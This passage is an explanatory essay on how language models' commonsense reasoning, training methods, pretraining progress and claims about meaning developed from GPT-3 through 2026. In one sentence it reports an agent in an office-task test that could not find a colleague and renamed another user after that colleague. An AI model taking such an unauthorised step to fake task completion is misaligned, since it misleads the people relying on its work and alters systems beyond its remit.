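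Alexander also tried nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it in January 2020, and judged that the new model got between five and seven right. One doubtful case was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model continued with "Spanish". Alexander thought this reasonable, since people from New Jersey rarely mention that they speak English. When he reworded the prompt to be about such a person's most likely first language, the model answered "English".

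Davis and Marcus replied the same month by running 80 of their prompts on the updated GPT-3. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, and in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* they called this only a slight improvement on 2020.

### Six prompts or eighty

The results of the two reruns are closer than their conclusions suggest. On Alexander's six prompts, Davis and Marcus recorded three successes, two failures and one flawed answer, the same 50 per cent success rate they found for all 80. Alexander's result looks like a large improvement because he took his prompts from a list of failures, so the earlier score on them was zero.

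Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting only failures can reveal gains but not losses, and the 2022 version of GPT-3 did fail some questions that the 2020 version had answered correctly. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly said that seven frogs were on a log after it started with six, two left and three joined, but the 2022 version said five. The 2020 version had also recognised that a photograph including two artists whose lives never overlapped was fake, but the 2022 version simply dated it to 1928 or later.

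Retesting failures can also make luck look like progress. If a model gets each prompt right half the time at random, it will get half of its failures right on a second try with no change to the model. The GPT-3 of 2020 had already given acceptable answers about the dining table and the lemonade at its other setting, so it was already capable of two of Alexander's four corrected answers.

Davis and Marcus's comparison has a different flaw. They ran every prompt at a temperature of 0.7, but compared the result with a 2020 total that mixed this setting with temperature 0:

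| Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, both settings | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2020, temperature 0 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 31% | 55% | 15% |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

At the same temperature, successes rose from 31 to 50 per cent, too large a change to be due to chance. Other settings may explain some of the increase, since the 2020 runs at 0.7 also used a setting that discouraged repeated words.

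Davis and Marcus graded strictly, as they said. In one story, a restaurant has forgotten your spoon. The model suggested asking the waiter for one or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw, and they failed this answer because of the fork. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a napkin, and the model wrote that the napkin fell apart and ended up on the person's shirt. They failed that too, but accepted a cookie disintegrating in the same drink. They could also be generous, as when they passed a story in which a cat asks a mouse how it keeps disappearing. Changing the first two grades would raise the score only to 42 out of 80.

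The 2022 model included George, whom GPT-3 had twice left out of the party. It still failed all four prompts about an astronaut on the Moon during an eclipse.

In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave all 15 of its prompts to GPT-4, which answered every one correctly. A model with a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts, so this was very unlikely to be luck. But the prompts were again ones that earlier models had failed, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4 would do on prompts those models had answered correctly.

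### Had somebody patched the answers?

A newer model may answer a published question correctly only because the question and its answer have since entered the training data, which researchers call contamination. Marcus and Davis's article would have helped a model trained on it, because it explained what sensible people do with a table that is too wide for a door. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so outsiders could not check for contamination.

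The economist Gary Smith suspected that people were correcting GPT-3's bad answers by hand. In January 2022 he asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, and got contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he asked twice more, and both answers advised against it. Smith had read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors, and he concluded that they were making the corrections. He then asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. GPT-3 replied that there was no definitive answer, but a day later it recommended the match. The same question about a box or a match still got an evasive answer, which suggested that the fix applied only to the original wording.

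Smith later accepted he had been mistaken. The contractors had helped produce the model's training data, and OpenAI said it did not hire people to edit answers. Someone else asked the campfire question several times in a row and got "A match" on one try and "either a match or a bat" on another, so the overnight improvement was probably chance.

Rewording a question is a better check for memorised answers than repeating it. Alexander tried a similar new prompt alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. Someone else reworded a couple of the prompts for GPT-4, and it did just as well. These checks are small, but they make it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the improvement.

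Rewording a question can also show that a failure persists across different phrasings. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told the updated GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. Davis added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. The response was that burying the cow would take a few hours and that a new cow would take nine months to be born. Davis tried five more versions of the question. In one answer the cow came back to life as a museum exhibit, in another it did so on Judgment Day, and in a third a vet revived it with a defibrillator, though that answer included the caveat that the cow would more likely remain dead.

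Correcting a single prompt would not have fixed all of these failures. But when Davis asked whether the cow would ever be alive again, the model answered no. It could produce the right answer, but a question beginning with "when" led it to give a time instead. Davis admits that he chose the examples partly because the model failed on them.

### Instances and classes

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he argued that the examples had only ever illustrated general problems, and that no model had solved any of these. His list included biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and avoiding non sequiturs. He thought the systems still lacked an internal model of the world, and that more text had only made them better at matching patterns.

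One of the 2020 prompts involved an astronaut on the far side of the Moon, from which the Earth is never visible. More than four years later, Davis and Marcus reported in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that a newer OpenAI model still seemed to place the Earth in such an astronaut's sky. The model also confused a pendulum's upswing with its downswing. They agreed that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but wrote that "examples keep rolling in because no robust solution has been found". They also cited a test in which the best model completed 24 per cent of 175 office tasks. During one task, a model that couldn't find a colleague on the chat system renamed another user after that colleague.

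In 2022 Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, provided that OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically GPT-3 with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, which meant the bet could not have settled anything.

It also left out how often the model would fail. Suppose two critics try 200 prompts in a day. A model that fails on half of them gives the critics 100 examples, and one that fails on 5 per cent gives them 10. Either list would be enough for an article, though the second model fails a tenth as often. Marcus allowed that they might find fewer howlers per attempt with GPT-4, and that rate would have been far more informative than the examples.

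Alexander also doubted that such mistakes reveal a missing faculty. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. Nobody concludes that a five-year-old lacks a faculty that adults have, so a weak score may mean that an ability is still developing. He tested only one child, but the argument would still hold if the score were somewhat different. Alexander gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, for example by beating a ten-year-old at them.

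Others challenged Marcus by arguing that if a class of problems really stays hard, someone should be able to turn it into a fixed test that each new model fails. Collections of new failures can't serve as such a test. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists 14 studies from 2016 to 2025, on subjects from translation to rhyme, but only a few return to earlier questions. The list is a good record of what models got wrong at each date, but it doesn't show much about how fast they improved.

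### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022, Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI image generators would be able to combine the details of a prompt correctly by June 2025. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the generators of the time tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought a program would need a real model of the world to get such combinations right. They fixed five prompts and allowed ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail.

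| Date | Best program tried | Prompts satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander scored the December 2024 results himself. He had already declared victory in September 2022, but professional data labellers rejected two of the three images he counted. He reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled in his favour in 2025. The terms were lenient, because a program that gets each image right only 20 per cent of the time has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. GPT-4o, however, satisfied every prompt on the first try.

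Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. The prompts had been public for three years, and developers can train a program on variations of any known example. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a prompt that GPT-4o failed, involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven holding a key. He compared the failure to a person forgetting part of a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison was right.

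Prompts with more details are harder to satisfy, even for a program that is steadily improving. If it gets each detail right 90 per cent of the time, independently, it will satisfy a prompt with four details 66 per cent of the time and one with twelve details 28 per cent of the time. The failures Marcus reported are therefore good evidence against mastery, but they don't show that progress had stopped. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

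### A test that stayed hard for two years

SimpleBench, from 2024, is the closest thing to the test that Marcus's opponents wanted. Its developers wrote questions that ordinary people could answer and the leading models could not. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Later scores come from Doroshenko, who tracks leaderboards, and from *SimpleBench* (2026) by Tabbit, a browser company that recorded the rankings on 8 September 2026.

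| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 17.8% |
| o1-preview, 2024 | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, September 2026 | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 86.6% |

GPT-4o, a much stronger model than GPT-3, did hardly better than guessing. That supports Marcus's view that this kind of failure persisted after newer models could handle the individual examples. But by September 2026, the best models did roughly as well as people. They were not clearly ahead, because the human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each and could easily be off by five points.

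### The car wash

While scores on SimpleBench were rising, many of the same companies' models failed a new question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a user of the social network Mastodon, who asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, where he wanted to wash his car. All four told him to walk, although he needed to take the car with him.

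In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks put a version of the question to 12 families of models between March and May 2026. Of 89 runs, 34 (38 per cent) failed. Four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word when he switched off their reasoning mode, and three of them got it right when he switched it on. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. Mistral's default model went from two correct answers in three modes to none, so newer versions could still lose abilities, as with the frogs. Horrocks tried most configurations only once, so any single result is unreliable.

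The surrounding prompt could matter more than the choice of model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports 20 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 under each of three conditions. With only a short set of reasoning instructions, the model was right in all 20 trials and in all of another 100. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in products, it was right in six of 20 trials with one prompt and in none with the other.

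One question can't show how widespread a weakness is. For *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 easy questions of 20 kinds, such as whether to google the troubleshooting steps when your internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning got 80.3 per cent right, GPT-5.4 without reasoning got 70.7 per cent and GPT-4o got 39.7 per cent. Questions like the car wash one were among the hardest, with an average score of 40 per cent across eight models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly on every run. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the stated total of 300 responses per model implies three runs, and the scores for each kind of question fit that number. Three correct answers out of three are much weaker evidence of reliability than ten out of ten. Tang also had no formal human score for comparison.

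Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found the highest failure rates, in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They built 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and filled them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. A good answer has to point out the problem and not supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 54.8 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5 per cent, while eight of the 12 models scored below 30 per cent. Adding more numbers to a request made failure more likely.

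Wu and colleagues rewrote each request until a strong model failed on it, so these rates do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Their method was a more systematic version of the filter that Marcus and Davis had used in 2020. Both leading models date from April 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The results show that a determined search could still find many simple failures in the strongest models of that spring.

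Wu and colleagues also examined why the models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the problem in 31.1 per cent of cases. In another 13.5 per cent it noticed the problem but gave a plan anyway, much as GPT-3 had said that a dead cow gives no milk and then offered 49 gallons as another solution. When Wu and colleagues asked four of the models about the underlying fact in such cases, without the misleading request, each model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

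Lacker's question about how many eyes the sun has, Davis's dead cow question and the car wash question all use wording that invites an answer common sense rules out. Failure on such questions is the best candidate for a type of failure that has lasted from GPT-3 to 2026. It supports Marcus's complaint about reliability more than his claim that the models lack the relevant knowledge, because they usually produce that knowledge when asked for it directly.

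In 2020 Marcus and Davis objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will produce the right answer. That objection is now somewhat weaker. Wu and colleagues began every request with one general instruction, to check first whether the task was feasible, and the two models they tried did substantially better without the user having to know what the trap was. But every request in the test contained a trap, so the results don't show how often the instruction would make a model object to a sensible request. When Sabeti taught GPT-3 to reject nonsense, it also rejected some sensible questions.

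## 2022 to 2026: what was added to language models, and whether scale alone would have done

The models that succeeded where GPT-3 had failed differed from it in more than size. Between 2022 and 2026, developers got language models to write out their reasoning, trained them to follow instructions, rewarded them for right answers and connected them to other software. These additions seem to support the sceptics, who had said that scale would not be enough. But if the additions were minor and worked only on very large networks, the believers in scale were mostly right.

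### One added sentence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google wrote few-shot prompts whose solved examples showed the steps leading to each answer, not just the answer. The model then wrote out steps for the new question as well. With this change, Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM solved 56.9 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, up from 17.9 per cent.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues got a similar effect without examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they gave the model its own text, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced. In a problem about buying five roses and five daisies at 6 dollars each, the model worked out 30 dollars for the roses, 30 for the daisies and 60 in total.

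On MultiArith, a test of problems like this, the added sentence raised the score from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent without changing any of the model's parameters. However, this was not the GPT-3 of 2020. It was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, starting from a version that had also learned from a lot of computer code. Kojima and colleagues tested the original models too:

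| Model | Question only | Eight examples, answers only | Added sentence | Eight examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 1.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 6.3% |
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3% | 8.1% | 19.0% | 44.3% |
| text-davinci-001 (instruction-tuned) | 8.0% | 14.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) | 17.7% | 33.7% | 78.7% | 93.0% |

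The added sentence raised the original GPT-3's score from 3 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's further training alone raised it to 18 per cent, and the two together raised it to 79 per cent. The 6.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from the sentence.

The wording mattered. Kojima and colleagues tried adding 16 different phrases to prompts for text-davinci-002, and six that encouraged careful reasoning scored above 70 per cent. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8 per cent and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5, about the same as adding nothing. Memorised answers can't easily explain the gain, since the model would have had those answers without the added phrase too. In a sample of 50 correct answers, 47 also had correct written steps.

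This is good evidence for Gwern's rule that a failed prompt does not prove an ability is missing. The original GPT-3 could solve 44 per cent of these problems, but anyone who simply asked it the questions would have recorded a score of 3 per cent.

Still, the sentence did more than reveal a hidden ability to solve the problems. It got the model to write out steps, which gets around the limit on computation per token that LeCun had complained about and gives the model somewhere to keep its intermediate results. Most people can multiply 47 by 86 on paper but not in their heads, so whether they "can" do it depends on whether they are allowed paper. GPT-3 could already perform many of the individual steps and, to some extent, order them, but it rarely did so unless the prompt called for it.

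The sentence did not help with common sense, which Marcus and Davis had mostly tested. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, text-davinci-002's score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. Some of the wrong answers came after sensible reasoning. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model listed exercise, a healthy diet and sleep, then picked three of the five options instead of one.

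### Training after pretraining

In March 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests and ranked the model's own answers. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions then served as rewards for the model. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They found the small model's answers more useful, which doesn't mean it had more knowledge. Tuning the largest version took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training, or pretraining.

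Developers made reasoning models by rewarding language models for answers that a computer could check. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, scored 74 per cent on that year's AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while GPT-4o scored 12 per cent. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one of its own in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained a base model without giving it any worked solutions to imitate, rewarding it only for correct final answers and for following a required layout. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

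In DeepSeek's method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets a score of

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and those in answers with negative scores less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The right ones then score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

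A model that solves a problem 15 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.08 per cent chance. This kind of training therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. It can still improve the model well beyond its starting point, because a model that has mastered easier problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally.

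Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI is more cautious about how much each change contributed, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up at about that time on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at such conditions. If so, part of the improvement was specific to what developers trained for.

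In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from reinforcement learning, at different times. If he is right, Anthropic's recent speed-up is weaker evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, which was the main reason for the AI Futures Project's short forecast.

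### Handing over the arithmetic

Even with worked solutions in its prompt, text-davinci-002 got 42 of MultiArith's 600 problems wrong. Eleven of those errors were calculation mistakes that a calculator would have prevented.

In late 2022, Luyu Gao and colleagues had Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, write a short program for each maths problem, which a computer then ran. On a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, this method solved 61 per cent of the problems, compared with 23 per cent when Codex did the arithmetic in text. The model still had to understand each problem well enough to write the program, but the computer did the arithmetic.

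### Did pretraining stall?

Meanwhile, the gains from making models larger seemed to be shrinking. In November 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later, Ilya Sutskever, one of the early believers in scale, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because the internet holds a limited amount of training data.

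OpenAI's own figures appeared in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the prediction error of its base models on code from inside the company. The measure is

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the probability a model gives to "chocolate" after "I really like". According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. They are not comparable with the loss of 1.73 for GPT-3, which comes from different text.

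*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that OpenAI's models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

Prediction then began to improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

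The sevenfold figure may overstate how fundamental the change was. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Log-perplexity fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026. That is about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slow rate rather than seven times. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

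Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which measures of prediction don't capture.

Even if OpenAI was only catching up, the recovery counts against the view that text prediction had reached its limit in 2024. But better prediction was not the only source of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models. Among those whose base models predicted text equally well, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall (margin 35 to 75 per cent). By this estimate, around half of the progress came from something other than better prediction, though Ivanov is unsure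 whether the same holds for the leading companies' private models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, and noted that such curves leave out reinforcement learning.

### From school sums to the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it would explain much about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an unreleased Claude model's attempt to prove it in August. The model did not succeed, but it showed that a larger share of the zeros lies on the line than mathematicians had previously proved.

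In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. By October AI had also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that rules out zeros beyond a certain distance from the critical line. Human experts have worked through that proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called the implications "staggering".

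The proof of the full hypothesis, found by Levent Alpöge and Claude, followed on 20 November. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. Nobody has a version people can read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

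### New ideas or cheap additions?

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker debated scaling with Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, and separated two questions that arguments about GPT-3 often mix. The scientific question is whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether better AI can be built by enlarging such models or requires other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and reasoning with explicit propositions. A machine can match a human skill by different means, so engineering success would not settle the scientific question. Pinker also thought "general intelligence" had no clear meaning, and Aaronson replied by asking him to imagine Einstein's mind running a thousand times faster.

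The additions since then have made language models more useful but no better as models of the mind, because no child learns arithmetic from millions of automatically graded attempts. As for usefulness, Pinker remarked that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs except to show off, but that changed within a year.

Marcus can claim the additions as the kind of help he had called for. In March 2022 he argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall" and needed to be combined with symbol manipulation, meaning programs that apply exact rules to explicit symbols. Python and Lean are such programs, and Lean's library of formal mathematics is close to the database that Pinker had in mind. But Marcus expected the missing techniques to take a long time to invent, although Python dates from 1991 and Lean from 2013. Much of the remaining work was training language models to use them.

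Pachocki takes the opposite view, that the methods built on top of pretraining are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Raschka similarly writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Kojima and colleagues' results support this view, because the prompt "Let's think step by step" did almost nothing for small models. The way reinforcement learning works also supports it, since a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from.

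Small models can reason too, but they seem to need training on a larger model's reasoning to do it well. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47 per cent on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning. The same model scored 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on reasoning written by the much larger R1.

Nobody has tested scale alone up to the level of the 2026 models, because developers adopted the additions as soon as they worked. PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, gives some idea of what scale might have achieved. It solved 12.5 per cent of GSM8K problems when it had to answer immediately, and 43 per cent with the added sentence. Larger models that answer immediately therefore seem to improve very slowly, even at school arithmetic. But letting a model write out its reasoning takes no new training or design, and if that still counts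 as scale alone, scale achieved much more than most sceptics expected.

Reinforcement learning is harder to count as scale, because it replaces the goal of predicting human text with the goal of being right. In that sense, the sceptics were correct that prediction needed a supplement. But the field already had this idea in 2020, when the GPT-3 paper suggested supplementing prediction with reinforcement learning.

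## 2021 to 2026: evidence on whether models trained on text represent meaning

Bender and Koller argued in July 2020 that text alone cannot teach meaning, relying largely on thought experiments about an octopus and about Java code. From 2021, other researchers tried to formalise the argument mathematically, and philosophers disputed what meaning requires. Several groups also examined the internal workings of language models for representations of the things their training data described.

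### What unit tests can teach

Bender and Koller had granted that unit tests, which state what result a piece of code should give, might reveal the meaning of Java. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Yoav Goldberg and colleagues asked how much such tests could teach a perfect learner with unlimited data. Goldberg also criticised the "stochastic parrots" paper that year.

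Their learner can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. After finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't make queries, must then determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If the second program always succeeds, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language.

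Emulation is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the order. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3", so they get the same representation. The search always ends because every expression equals itself.

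Emulation can be impossible if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that resemble Python but contain a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program has an ordinary number n and a function, leq(), that returns true if n is less than M. The learner has to represent leq() so that the second program can check whether leq() has the same value as True.

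Suppose M is infinite, and the largest n the learner asks about is 1,000. It finds that leq() is true every time. It would get the same answers if M were 1,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases. But when n is 2,000, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second, so the second program must be wrong about one of them. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises with a larger M.

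The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know M beforehand, must stop after finitely many questions and may never make a mistake, however large n is. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find where leq() changes from true to false in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. A learner that could run the programs but not look up M would also fail, since each run reveals the answer for only one n. Both fail because they have to generalise from finitely many cases to infinitely many, and contact with the physical world doesn't remove that problem. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code.

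### Meaning from what people bother to say

A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) supported the other side with a proof about entailment, the relation in which one sentence follows from another.

If someone writes "I have two cats", the next sentence is unlikely to be "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is much more likely. How often two sentences occur together therefore depends partly on whether one implies or contradicts the other.

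In the simplest version of the proof, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x and then sentence y,

x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". Everyone who believes x also believes y, so a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. But a speaker who has said y is less likely to say x next than to repeat y, because some people who say y think John has only one cat and wouldn't say x.

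The main result is about more realistic, cooperative speakers, who try to tell a listener something new without using too many words. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, then y) ÷ p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) ÷ p(y, then stop)

In other words, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. A model that predicted such speakers perfectly would contain full information about which sentences follow from which. These relations are a large part of meaning, though they connect sentences with each other and not with the things they describe.

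Counting sentences is an impractical way to test entailment. Merrill and colleagues estimated that it would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. For ten-word sentences it would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model would have to generalise from far less text, and Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models estimated the probability of rare texts well enough for such tests.

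Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. The models' probabilities separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better on the main collections of examples. But on those collections, entailed sentences were more probable than the others, although under the theory they should have been less probable.

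The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. Depending on the source, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas perfectly cooperative speakers would produce at most a few such sentences in 100,000. The reversal is therefore stronger evidence against the theory of speakers than against the idea that text carries information about meaning. However, an entailed sentence often shares words with the one before it, which may partly explain why models assign it a high probability.

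### Concepts without objects

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between language and something outside it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that many words have meaning without an object to refer to. People understand "justice", and also "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on any particular object. A stamp could be made of glass, or be a scent that intelligent ants can read, as long as someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

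On this view, called conceptual role theory, the concept of a stamp consists mainly of its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. Text is full of clues to these relations, because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that language models have all of human meaning. They treat reference, the connection between a word and a thing, as one part of a concept, and think reference matters more for some words than for others. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew it was H₂O.

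The best answer on Bender and Koller's side is in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They consider the word "and". "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and otherwise false. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, without expressing any thought. The pattern amounts to "and" only if A and B already stand for statements, so A and B can't get their meaning from such relations.

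This argument is convincing for one small pattern, which fits countless things, but less so for the relations among tens of thousands of words. Hardly anything except stamps is related to payment, letters and delivery in all the ways that stamps are, so a large enough pattern might fit only one part of the world. The pattern would still not be attached to the world, and whether meaning requires that depends on how one defines meaning.

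### Borrowed reference

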